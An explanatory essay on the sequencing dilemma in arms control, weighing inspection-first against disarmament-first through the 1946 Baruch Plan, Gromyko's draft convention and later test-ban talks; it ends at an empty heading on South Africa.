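# Inspection first or disarmament first: the sequencing dilemma in arms control

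## What inspection and disarmament mean, and why their order matters

Arms control is the limiting of weapons by rival states, usually through agreements. Most such agreements require the parties to disarm, for instance by destroying missiles or closing a factory, and to let inspectors check that they have done so. The sequencing dilemma is the question of which should come first. A state that disarms before the checks work may discover later that its rival did not disarm, but if it lets inspectors in before anyone disarms, it may show its rival where its weapons and factories are and receive nothing in return.

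Before the Second World War the question of order hardly came up, because states mostly trusted one another to honour arms treaties, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The atomic bomb made trust look inadequate. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for checks back to the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, which in January 1946 called for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" to protect complying states from violators. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia has expired without a successor, and anyone who negotiates a new one will again have to decide whether inspection or disarmament comes first.

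### The terms

Disarmament and arms control overlap, and people often use the words interchangeably. Tulliu and Schmalberger define disarmament measures as those that reduce military capabilities or ban whole categories of weapons, on the assumption that weapons are the main source of tension and war. Arms control measures limit what states may deploy and how, and need not lower the total. Daase and Kuhn write in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a teaching text from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, that arms control can in extreme cases even include some rearmament to restore a balance. They also note that disarmament can mean either the end state, a world without a given weapon, or the process of getting there. The process is the more useful sense here because the sequencing dilemma arises with any cut.

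Verification is the process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement. Tulliu and Schmalberger divide it into monitoring (gathering information), analysis (working out what the information means) and determination (deciding whether a violation has occurred). An international organisation may do the first two, but the governments that signed the agreement make the determination.

Inspection is one way of verifying compliance with an arms control agreement. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors are present on a state's territory. The main alternative is what diplomats call national technical means, the satellites, radar, seismographs and other instruments a state uses to watch another from outside.

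In the talks of the 1940s to 1960s, "control" meant inspection and supervision by an international body. It could cover anything from a visit by observers to the "managerial control or ownership" of atomic plants in the American plan of 1946. A Soviet diplomat who offered "strict control" was offering checks of some kind, and the argument was usually about which kind.

Inspection has three overlapping functions, according to *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962). It deters violations, detects them, and reassures the parties that all is well. A state that keeps its word has an interest in giving that reassurance, and it knows better than any outsider how to do so.

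No inspection system is foolproof, and there is no agreement on how good one has to be. One standard requires verification to detect any violation in good time, while another requires it to detect only violations large enough to be dangerous. Finkelstein compared the choice to one between a fine net and a net with a large mesh. The choice matters a good deal for the order of steps, because requiring working inspection before any disarmament may be a modest demand under the looser standard and a nearly prohibitive one under the stricter standard.

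### What there is to inspect

Inspectors can examine the weapons a state is destroying or the arms it keeps, or search for arms and factories it has hidden. The state has to reveal far more for some of these tasks than for others.

The destruction of weapons is easy to inspect. A state brings an agreed number of tanks or aircraft to a central place and cuts them up in front of witnesses. The weapons are then gone, as Finkelstein observed, and the inspectors need to see nothing else.

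Retained arms are harder to verify than destroyed ones. Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and promises to cut them by 30 per cent, and inspectors watch it destroy 300. If the declaration was true, 700 remain. If the state really had 1,400, it still has 1,100, which is more than it originally declared, and inspectors could not have detected this at the destruction site. They have to check the original declaration (Tulliu and Schmalberger call this a baseline inspection) and then count the remaining missiles, which means visiting forces that are still in service.

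Hidden arms and hidden production are harder still to inspect, because the sites are undeclared. To verify a halt in production, for example, inspectors must confirm that the declared plant has stopped and stays stopped, and that no secret plant has taken over its work. Some treaties let a party that suspects a secret site request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it names.

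The United States and the Soviet Union divided along these lines. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes an exchange in 1961, just after the two governments had signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. The American negotiator, John McCloy, insisted that verification must also show that retained forces stayed within agreed levels. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, replied that Moscow favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed" to control over armaments. Finkelstein criticised the Soviet position because nobody can confirm a cut to a fixed level without counting what remains. But he conceded that inspectors would have to visit launching sites to count strategic missiles, and that what they learned there would have some strategic value.

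### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

Cheating risk is the danger that one side keeps or builds forbidden weapons while the other has given up its own. Exposure risk is the danger that what inspectors learn helps the other side attack, coerce or outcompete the inspected state. Monitoring, the usual remedy for cheating risk, increases exposure risk. Daase and Kuhn write that monitoring protects a state from being cheated but requires each party to be at least partly open about its capabilities and deployment plans, and that the line between this openness and espionage is fine. SIPRI wrote that data one government office uses as evidence of compliance can help another office aim nuclear missiles.

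A simple example shows how the order of steps shifts danger from one side to the other. Side A holds 100 weapons. Side B holds none but has five secret sites where it could build one weapon a month. The two sides agree that neither will have any weapons.

If A disarms at once and the inspectors arrive a year later, B may by then hold 12 weapons to A's none. The damage grows with the delay. Inspectors who came after three months would find at most three weapons. The damage also depends on how far A has already disarmed. If A still had 100 weapons, B's 12 hidden ones would be unwelcome but would leave A well ahead, whereas if A had none, they would give B a monopoly. Finkelstein made the same point about the later stages of any disarmament plan, when a small violation brings a greater advantage because the permitted forces are smaller.

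If the order is reversed, the inspectors map the five sites first, and A may then keep its weapons, either because it never meant to disarm or because a new government has changed its mind. A had the same 100 weapons before the inspection but did not know where to aim them. Now it could assign twenty to each site. It might never need to fire one, because B would know that A could destroy the whole programme and would have to bargain accordingly.

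In this example A is the leading side, which holds the advantage the agreement would remove, and B is the lagging side. Each side risks being cheated and being exposed. If A hid five of its 100 weapons, B would be cheated but would face five weapons instead of 100. That is an improvement unless B has meanwhile given up the sites that were its only way of catching up. A's bases would be open to B's inspectors, but B has no weapons to aim at them. The leading side therefore usually fears cheating more than exposure, while the lagging side usually fears exposure more. This follows from their starting positions, regardless of either government's honesty.

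SIPRI attributed Soviet and American attitudes to the countries' different historical, cultural and social experiences. This seems partly right. Finkelstein noted that secrecy in the Soviet Union protected a system of government as well as an arsenal, and a closed society has more to lose from inspectors. But he also noted that Soviet strategic strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did, and SIPRI observed that when hostile powers are clearly unequal in strength, opening territory to observation could endanger the weaker one. Two countries with unequal arsenals would therefore probably have disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first, even if their cultures had been identical.

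Leading powers have secrets too, many of them commercial. Finkelstein doubted that even an open society like the United States would easily accept inspection that might compromise industrial secrets. SIPRI quotes William Colby, a former director of the CIA, who was not sure that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

The example leaves out spies, satellites, allies and conventional forces, among other things. It also leaves out A's ability to rebuild, which directly affects the result. If A could build ten weapons a month, it would overtake B's 12 during the second month after the discovery, and the year's head start would be worth much less (assuming that B did not use it). On B's side, the relevant quantity is breakout time, the time a party needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it decides to break the agreement. B's breakout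 time for a first weapon is one month, which is too short for annual inspections to give warning.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The order would matter less if each side could reverse its step when the other failed to deliver. A state that halts production, for example, can restart it if the agreement collapses, having lost only the output of the idle months. If B had stopped production for six months and then left the agreement, it would have six fewer weapons than if it had continued, but its position would otherwise be unchanged.

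Revealing a location is different, because nobody can make the other side forget it. The harm depends on what is there. A mobile launcher can be moved the next morning, but a missile silo or a large factory cannot, so a state that wants to restore the secrecy of a fixed site has to build another one elsewhere. Destroying a stock of weapons is also nearly irreversible. A state that has kept its designs, engineers and materials can make more, but this takes time and money, and in the meantime it has none, which is the situation it feared.

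A state risks little by offering to halt weapons production because it can restart later, but for the same reason inspectors have to keep returning to check that the halt still holds. Destroying a weapon is riskier for the state, though inspectors need to witness it only once. Negotiators looking for a safe opening move therefore seldom find one that is both easy to reverse and easy to verify.

Irreversible steps are also risky because political relations can change. SIPRI remarked that a technical problem once solved stays solved, while détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. Finkelstein thought that governments would inevitably be pessimistic, or at least conservative, about the future under an arms agreement, because they cannot stake their countries' safety on the hope that good feeling will last. A government deciding whether to hand over a list of sites or scrap its last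 missiles has to consider who may be in power on the other side in ten years.

In these terms, the dispute is over which side takes an irreversible step in exchange for a promise. If disarmament comes first, the leading side destroys its stock and then waits for the inspectors. If inspection comes first, the lagging side opens its sites and then waits for the weapons to be destroyed.

### Two slogans and three positions

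Finkelstein's study records that by 1962 the two sides had reduced their argument to slogans. The Soviet slogan was "no more control than there is disarmament", and the Western one was "no more disarmament than there is control".

Taken literally, the two slogans are compatible. The first limits inspection to the amount of disarmament, and the second limits disarmament to the amount of inspection, so both are satisfied if the two rise together in equal amounts. But inspection and disarmament have no common unit of measurement, so each side could claim that the other was running ahead. Neither slogan settles who goes first within each round. Finkelstein thought the difference over the role of inspection was too deep for any rewording to bridge, and he warned in his study that slogans had led people to oversimplify the subject.

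This argument has produced three positions on the order of steps. Advocates of inspection first want a working system of checks before anyone gives up weapons or capability. Advocates of disarmament first want states to ban or destroy the weapons before they open themselves to inspection. Advocates of matched steps want the parties to exchange each portion of disarmament for a portion of inspection or some other concession. Negotiators in the later talks over North Korea's nuclear programme called this "action for action".

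## The case for inspection first

The United States was the first government to argue at length for inspection first. In 1946 it alone had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once a system of international control was working. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, drawn up in March by five State Department consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, set out the scheme. It was named after the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal, and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State who headed the committee above them. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chief negotiator, presented a tougher version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission.

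### Control as ownership

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by rejecting the arrangement most people had in mind, a ban on atomic bombs policed by inspectors. Developing atomic power and developing atomic bombs involve much of the same work. A country that had promised not to build bombs could therefore own nearly everything it needed to build them, and other countries would have only its word that it would not take the last steps. Inspection would not give them enough assurance. The group cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant (a factory that enriches uranium) would need 300 inspectors, and it doubted that able scientists would want such dreary work.

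The board proposed taking dangerous activities out of national hands. An international Atomic Development Authority would control uranium supplies and run the plants that made bomb material, while states and private firms kept the safer uses. Inspection would be much easier, because nobody would have to work out what a plant was for. If anyone but the Authority operated such a plant, that alone would be a violation.

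"Inspection first" now meant that the United States would disarm only after an international industry was working, with mines, laboratories and factories in many countries. Building that industry would take years.

### What the United States would disclose and what it would keep

One of the board's criteria was that if a plan failed, a nation such as the United States should "still be in a relatively secure position". In the final part of its study, on the transition to international control, the board applied this criterion to the American monopoly, which rested on knowledge and physical facilities. Plants and stockpiles take time to move, so governments could schedule their transfer. Nobody can take back knowledge, so the board proposed to release it in portions, each only when the Authority needed it. Acheson's committee identified four points of release in its covering letter.

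| When | What the United States would disclose | What it would still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| While the UN discussed the plan | Enough theory for other governments to judge whether the plan could work | Most other secret science, industrial know-how, bomb design |
| When governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Industrial know-how, bomb design |
| When the Authority was ready to start industrial production | Industrial know-how | Bomb design |
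| When the Authority was ready to take on research into explosives | Bomb design | Nothing |

Even in this plan, the leading side had to take the first irreversible step. Barnard and colleagues accepted this because the UN commission could not begin its work without some of the secret information, and they warned that too cautious a release might prevent the Authority from ever being established. But they kept the step small. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a rival up to one year of a five-year programme, and it doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could manage a programme that fast. A panel that included the wartime heads of the main atomic laboratories had also already recommended publishing most of the information, sooner or later, for the sake of American science and security, even if there was never any international control.

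Physical transfers would start with raw materials, because the Authority could do nothing else reliably until it knew where the world's uranium was. Industrial plants would follow, and explosives would come last. In the meantime the United States would keep its bombs, its bomb material, the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and it could go on making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote that the plan required an end to manufacture "at some stage" but left the American government to decide which. If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

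The other countries would also benefit, but later. Barnard and colleagues admitted that, as things stood, nations that feared the United States had to rely on its peaceful intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The Authority would eventually spread its plants around the world, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.

### Baruch's version

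Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept both the Authority and the stages but was more definite than the board about the end of bomb-making. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set up punishments for violators. By then, the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy. The charter would have to fix the stages, or at least the means of passing from one to the next. Until states had ratified the treaty, the United States would disclose only what the UN commission needed for its discussions.

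Baruch's main addition was punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against a violator, and Baruch wanted no veto in this one field. He argued that there would be little time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to *Negotiating International Control*, the US Department of Energy's history of the talks, the Acheson-Lilienthal report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

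Baruch's addition made punishment part of the system that had to exist before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union would therefore have to surrender its veto on atomic matters, as well as admit the Authority, before the last American bomb was gone. Even without the veto, punishment might not follow. After a talk with Oppenheimer in April, Baruch's colleague John Hancock doubted that Americans would bring themselves to make an atomic attack because some foreign nation "gets off the reservation", and he called this the crux of the issue.

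### The argument

One reason to inspect first is that a state cannot quickly undo its own disarmament. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated early in 1946 that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with outside help, and 15 to 20 years without it. The United States could rebuild faster than that, but if it had scrapped its plants as well as its bombs, a rival with a hidden programme might still overtake it. The bombs also made up for a shrinking army. According to the Department of Energy's history, the United States was rapidly demobilising and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, so it refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

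Nobody can check a promise to give up weapons without inspectors. Baruch said that earlier attempts at "simple renunciation" had failed and that no one would have faith in another. Barnard and colleagues added that a bare promise can make things worse. A bomb is most useful as a surprise, so each government that has only its neighbour's word will wonder whether the neighbour is keeping it. That suspicion gives it a reason to start a secret programme of its own. On this reasoning, a ban without inspection could fail even if every government signed it honestly.

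The Joint Chiefs wrote that atomic weapons favor surprise attack and that authoritarian states could most easily launch one. The secrecy of such states would also help them break a ban. The world knew where the main American plants were, since Barnard and colleagues had named them in a pamphlet that the government sold for 20 cents, whereas the Soviet Union relied on hiding its military and industrial sites. If both countries had signed a ban without admitting inspectors, Moscow would have known much more about American compliance than Washington knew about Soviet compliance.

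This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because open societies can also hide weapons work. When Baruch's delegation met American military officers in August 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American industrial plants, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). In January 1947, according to a French adviser at the UN talks, Britain's Labour government decided in the greatest secrecy to build nuclear weapons. The asymmetry between open and closed societies was real but a matter of degree, which is a reason to have inspectors in both countries.

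The last step in the argument is ratification. The Senate must approve an American treaty by a two-thirds vote, so a president needs support from both parties. Baruch told the officers in August that Tom Connally, a Democrat, and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. Admiral Richmond Turner recalled that Vandenberg insisted on a clarification when he read the UN resolution that created the commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes then explained that governments would set up the Authority in stages that kept a balance of security among them. Congress was unwilling to take risks. In July, while Baruch was offering to share atomic knowledge, it passed an Atomic Energy Act that ended wartime cooperation even with Britain.

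A government can make the ratification argument without accusing its rival of anything. Even if Stalin had been honest, the Senate would probably not have approved a treaty that scrapped American bombs on trust. But the same argument casts doubt on the leader's own promise to disarm later. Acheson's committee had written that the American government would decide when to stop making bombs under its "constitutional processes" and in light of the world situation. Unless the treaty fixed the date or conditions for stopping, the Soviet Union would be opening its territory to inspectors in return for a step that a later president or Congress might refuse to take.

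### Who decides that control is effective?

The most obvious gap in Baruch's speech was that he never said who would decide when control was "effective", the condition for ending American bomb-making. The United States had the most to lose from that finding, and some of its officials set a very high standard for it. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until methods of inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective". The Joint Chiefs wanted satisfactory safeguards before any release of specialised technology, but they also wrote that no inspection system could be 100 per cent effective and that 99 per cent was "no guarantee". Together, these two positions would have postponed disarmament indefinitely.

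Hancock replied in private at the August meeting that the United States could not decide alone when to dispose of the bombs. He said the treaty would have to state the exact conditions and who would decide whether they had been met, and that it would probably give that decision to the Authority. Such terms would have removed much of the objection. But his colleague General Matthew Ridgway understood the American position to be that the United States would give up its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Turner, another colleague, pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them at all.

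General George Kenney suggested that the UN's Military Staff Committee, which brings together the military chiefs of the five permanent members, should certify each stage. He liked that this would keep the veto, since the committee reports to the Security Council. But a veto over certification would mostly have helped the side that wanted to delay. The Soviet Union had no reason to block a finding that it was time for the United States to give up its bombs, whereas the United States might have had one. Kenney would therefore have kept a veto over when the United States had to disarm, even though Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishing violators.

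Another question is how good control has to be. In *A forerunner of the NPT* (1986), Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former adviser to the French delegation, recalled helping to draft a statement for the Western majority on the commission in 1948. The statement called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that no other nation could make them. Goldschmidt noted that by 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had done just that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they accept periodic inspection of a kind that the majority had dismissed as too feeble. His comparison suggests that the majority set its standard too high. But those 127 countries had no bombs to give up, and the nuclear-armed states kept theirs.

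### The missing dates

Neither American document contains a timetable. Barnard and colleagues defended this by arguing that only some steps, mainly the uranium survey, had to come in a fixed order for the plan to work. They left the timing of the rest, including the end of the American monopoly, to negotiation because it would affect only whether governments accepted the plan. They suggested that the charter might forbid certain steps until a set number of years had passed, or until the Authority had certified that it controlled raw materials.

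It was reasonable not to fix dates before negotiations began, but the dates mattered a great deal to the side that was behind. Groves told the August meeting that the stages would take at least five years even if they overlapped. According to Goldschmidt, most scientific experts thought the Soviet Union could build its first bomb in three to six years, and it tested one in 1949. On those estimates, Moscow would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme to be rid of the American bombs at about the time it could have had its own.

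The same figures gave the United States a reason to hurry. Acheson's consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever anyone did, so the monopoly would lose value while the talks went on. Stimson, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, had already questioned how long the country could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority". He thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether it was a willing partner when it did.

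### Bomb-making during the talks

Under the American plan, other countries would admit the Authority's geologists and engineers while the United States went on building bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice president, objected in a letter to Truman, who later asked him to resign. In the letter, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, Wallace (1946) wrote that continued bomb production, together with new bombers and overseas air bases, must make it seem to other countries that the United States was only "paying lip service to peace". He asked how Americans would feel if Russia had the bomb and they did not, and he wanted a treaty with a "definite sequence of events".

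In October 1946 Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, wrote a classified analysis of a halt to American bomb production (Wellerstein, 2012, *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)*). Tolman argued that a halt would not satisfy Moscow, which would say that production was continuing in secret or that the United States already had a large stockpile. He also warned that resuming production later would seriously damage international relations. That month Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, reached a similar conclusion after a Soviet diplomat told him that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Lindsay wrote that a halt would "in no way induce the Russians" to accept inspection.

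Tolman's first point is sound, and it applies to both sides. If Moscow could not believe in an American halt without inspectors, inspection had to begin in the United States as well, and Washington could have offered that at once. Lindsay's evidence was a single conversation. If the diplomat spoke for Stalin, that conversation counts against Baruch's plan as much as against a halt, because a government that wanted no outside control would have refused it whatever the order of the steps.

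### Half a dozen bombs

Goldschmidt also noted that by moving first the United States would have risked only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946, when the commission first met, and about two dozen by mid-1948. He thought Washington could not have hidden a significant number of bombs from so small a stock, so checking American disarmament would have been unusually easy in 1946. By the 1980s, in contrast, either superpower could have hidden many weapons without anyone noticing.

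The United States also had little to lose by giving up so few bombs. Wellerstein notes that it had no assembled weapons through 1947, only bomb material and other components (Goldschmidt's half dozen bombs were presumably sets of parts). He adds that if the country had stopped making bombs but continued to make fissile material, its military position would hardly have changed. If the plan failed, its plants, material and trained people would protect it, and Barnard and colleagues had relied on the plants for that purpose. The United States could probably have dismantled its few bombs before any inspector entered the Soviet Union and still been able to rebuild them long before any other country had one. The argument from irreversibility was therefore much stronger for the plants than for the bombs. The Soviet draft convention of June 1946 would have banned production as well as the bombs themselves,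 and so would have restricted more of what the United States relied on.

Such a gesture would have had one real drawback. The United States was ahead in 1946, but it would have had to reveal how few bombs it had, a figure so secret that Wellerstein is not sure whether even Tolman knew it. If the United States had declared its bombs and destroyed them in front of witnesses, Moscow would have learned that the force meant to hold back the Soviet army in Europe consisted of a handful of weapons, none of them ready to use.

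## The case for disarmament first

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a draft convention that banned atomic weapons and left inspection for later. In practice, the United States would have given up its bombs first and discussed control afterwards.

### The draft convention

The proposed Soviet convention has eight short articles, none of which mentions inspectors. The parties would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons. Within three months of the convention's entry into force, they would destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished. Within six months, each government would pass laws to punish violators severely. The full text is in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Progress Publishers, 1986), a collection of documents published in Moscow.

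Gromyko proposed two committees for the remaining work, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to advise on preventing harmful uses of atomic energy. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, the N.Z. Press Association's report of the speech, he also said that the secret of atomic energy could not stay with one country indefinitely and that the veto should remain "in any circumstances".

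Goldschmidt thought the draft amounted to unilateral American disarmament with no international control. That fairly describes the first three months, but the terms were less lopsided than they look. The convention would take effect only after the Security Council had approved it and all five permanent members had ratified it, so the Soviet Union would be bound from the same day as the United States. The draft also banned weapons but not the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium, so Oak Ridge and Hanford could have kept running as long as nobody turned their output into bombs. The United States would therefore have kept the plants that the Acheson-Lilienthal board was counting on if its own plan collapsed.

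The same gap would have helped the Soviet Union. Goldschmidt notes that its first reactor started up on Christmas Eve 1946. Under Gromyko's draft, that reactor would have been legal, and the Soviet government would not have had to report it to anyone. If officials had then begun to make bombs from its plutonium, only other Soviet officials would have had a duty to catch them.

### Gromyko's defence

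Other delegates asked Gromyko how the convention would work. On 26 July he replied that it faced no serious obstacles if governments were sincere, and that they had already shown with poison gas that they could agree to outlaw a weapon. He asked why anyone should stockpile atomic weapons if everyone wanted atomic energy only for the benefit of mankind. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of failed bans, including those on poisoned wells and dum-dum bullets. *Soviet's Proposal* (Otago Daily Times, 1946) reports that he added that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial warfare, yet all the major states had continued research and held large stocks during the war.

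The gas example is weaker than van Kleffens made it sound. The 1925 protocol banned only the use of gas, so keeping stocks did not violate it. Gromyko's draft banned possession too. But a ban on possession is harder to check than a ban on use, because the victims of a gas attack know it has happened, while a hidden stockpile may be known only to the state that owns it.

Five days later Gromyko argued that the United States had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace and security. He also denied that violators would answer only to their own governments, saying that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

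Gromyko was right that inspection cannot guarantee peace, but advocates of inspection first needed only enough warning to respond to a violation. He made a better argument in a June 1948 speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said that the possibility of cheating is an objection to every international agreement, yet governments still sign them. But most agreements do not require a state to scrap its most powerful weapon, so cheating on them does less harm to the states that comply.

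### What changed in 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented control proposals to go with the ban. By then the Western majority on the commission had adopted the principles of the American plan and was working out the details.

| | Soviet draft, 1946 | Soviet proposals, 1947 | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of atomic plants | Not mentioned | Each state | An international agency for the dangerous ones, with licences for the rest |
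| Inspectors | None | An international commission | The agency |
| What they could visit | Nothing | Mines, plants and stocks at intervals, and other places on suspicion of a violation | Any place that might hide a mine or plant |
| End of American bombs | Three months after entry into force | The same, before states conclude the control convention | The last stage, with no date |
| Punishment | National laws and the Security Council | The Security Council, with the veto | No veto |

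Soviet officials had dismissed inspection the previous summer, but now they proposed that foreigners weigh and analyse uranium in Soviet plants and check the accounts. They refused continuous inspection, which the Soviet representative said would turn into "supervision and management". Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He later pointed out that the proposals covered uranium mines, which NPT inspections leave out.

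The proposals were weak on finding secret plants. The commission could investigate suspected violations, but in 1947 it had no obvious way to find grounds for suspecting a factory in a closed city beyond the Urals. The majority gave this as one reason for rejecting the proposals by nine votes to two in April 1948.

The order of steps was the other obstacle. In his 1948 speech, Gromyko complained that the majority had never taken his offer seriously. The Soviet delegation had proposed that inspection of every plant making nuclear fuel begin as soon as "an appropriate convention or conventions" took effect. It had even accepted amendments to set up the control agency beforehand and to inspect mines and plants at the same time. The United States called the question untimely.

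Goldschmidt's account shows that this offer was less generous than it sounds. The Soviet representative insisted that the convention banning the bomb had to be in force before states concluded the convention on control. Inspectors would start work promptly once the control convention took effect, but nothing obliged the Soviet Union to conclude it after the United States had given up its bombs. Moscow accused Baruch of asking it to open its territory in return for an undated promise, but its own plan would have required the United States to disarm in return for a similar promise.

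### Inspection without disarmament

The case for disarmament first begins with the purpose of inspection. "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose", Gromyko told the Security Council, and the only purpose he recognised was to see that nobody made or used atomic weapons. Inspectors can check whether governments are keeping an agreed ban, but without one they can only collect information about the other side's factories. SIPRI described the Soviet view as being that attempts to verify military activities without disarmament are "tantamount to espionage".

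Espionage would have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States in 1946, because secrecy was its main protection against an American atomic attack. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs to threaten retaliation with and few other ways to protect a factory from a bomber carrying one, but it could hide the factory cheaply and at once. Under the majority plan, it would have lost that protection while the weapons that made it necessary still existed.

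Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet foreign ministry officials, later defended this reasoning in *Verification*. They wrote that it was "only logical" for the Soviet Union to refuse inspection without disarmament in the 1950s and 1960s, when the military balance was against it. They added that Western insistence on inspectors had created distrust that hardened into bias. But they considered the refusal outdated once the two powers reached parity, around 1970. If they are right, the exposure argument holds for a side only while it is militarily weaker.

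The argument for disarmament first was not peculiar to the Soviet Union. In March 1928, after other states had rejected its plan for total disarmament, the Soviet government proposed partial cuts that would fall most heavily on the strongest states. Its draft provided for international on-site inspection wherever there was well-founded suspicion of a violation. In 1926, Kokeyev and Androsov note, the American delegates to the same series of talks had instructions that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies. The Soviet Union was weak in 1928 and willing to admit inspectors, but only as part of an agreement that disarmed its rivals.

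### Stopping halfway

If the leading side disarms last, it can also stop before it has given up its weapons. The American plan began with a uranium survey that would have put foreign geologists in the Soviet Union years before the last American bomb was gone. Gromyko objected to this order, asking the Security Council, "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" He argued that control of raw materials alone would restrict other countries' freedom of action while the United States kept its own.

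He overstated his case when he claimed that Washington did not want control of its plants at all. Its plan put them under the authority as well, but only later and on no fixed date. If a new Congress had halted the process after the survey, the authority would have known where the Soviet uranium was and, under the majority plan, would have set quotas for mining it, so the Soviet programme could not have grown without the authority's consent. The United States would still have had its bombs and plants. It could have stalled without breaking the treaty by finding one reason after another why the next stage was not ready.

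Disarming first reduces this danger for the lagging side but does not eliminate it. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and then received a list of Soviet sites, it could have built new bombs and used the list. The time this took would have given the Soviet Union some protection, as would foreign inspectors at Hanford, who would have seen the work begin.

In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took this argument to its logical end by proposing to the UN General Assembly that all states disarm completely within four years. Once disarmament was complete, international inspectors would have free access everywhere, including the right to photograph from the air. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the aim was to reconcile inspection with the fear that, while any weapons remained, the information inspectors gathered would damage national security. A list of targets is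 of little use to a government without bombers or missiles. But the plan delayed full access until the stage when a small hidden stock would matter most.

### The bear in the woods

The remaining argument concerns bargaining. Time's *Russia*, a report on the nuclear test-ban talks in Geneva in the late 1950s, describes how the Soviet ambassador there, Semyon Tsarapkin, kept demanding an immediate ban, with inspection to be discussed later. He compared the Western approach to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. The two sides would debate whether to refrigerate the skin or pack it in mothballs, then quarrel over the brand of mothballs, and the bear would be "alive and well".

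Allan Krass, who wrote the SIPRI chapter, replied on the Americans' behalf that if no satisfactory preservative existed, the hunters would have shot the bear for nothing. But he saw advantages in Tsarapkin's approach. If the parties ask in advance how well the skin must keep, they can argue about it endlessly. Once they have the skin, both want to preserve it and have good reason to settle for the best available method.

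The comparison between inspecting weapons and preserving a hunted animal's skin fails because both hunters lose the same thing if the skin rots, but only the honest side loses if a weapons ban fails because the other side cheats in secret. The parties therefore do not share an interest in effective inspection, since a party that plans to cheat prefers it to be weak.

The kind of ban also matters. A halt to nuclear tests is easy to reverse, so a state can take the risk of stopping first and negotiating about inspectors afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did roughly that when they halted their tests in November 1958 without an inspection agreement. The halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. That it came quickly and held for nearly three years supports Tsarapkin's order, but the sides did not agree on inspection in that time, which counts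 against his theory of bargaining.

The joint statement of principles that McCloy and Zorin negotiated in 1961 had a similar result. On paper it gave the Soviet approach everything it required, an agreed goal of general and complete disarmament, and it even promised international inspectors "unrestricted access without veto to all places" as necessary for verification. Kokeyev and Androsov credit it with smoothing out differences over control but concede that it had no practical follow-up. The dispute over retained arms resumed at once. Krass wrote that most American negotiators saw complete disarmament as about as achievable as an anti-gravity machine, so agreeing to the principle did not commit them to much. He also thought insincerity was as easy to hide behind grand principles as behind demands for foolproof monitoring.

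An agreed goal probably helps more when it is specific and has a date. If the 1946 convention had set a date for eliminating the American bombs, conditional on a control agreement that was ready to sign, both sides would have had something to lose by delay.

### South Africa disarms first

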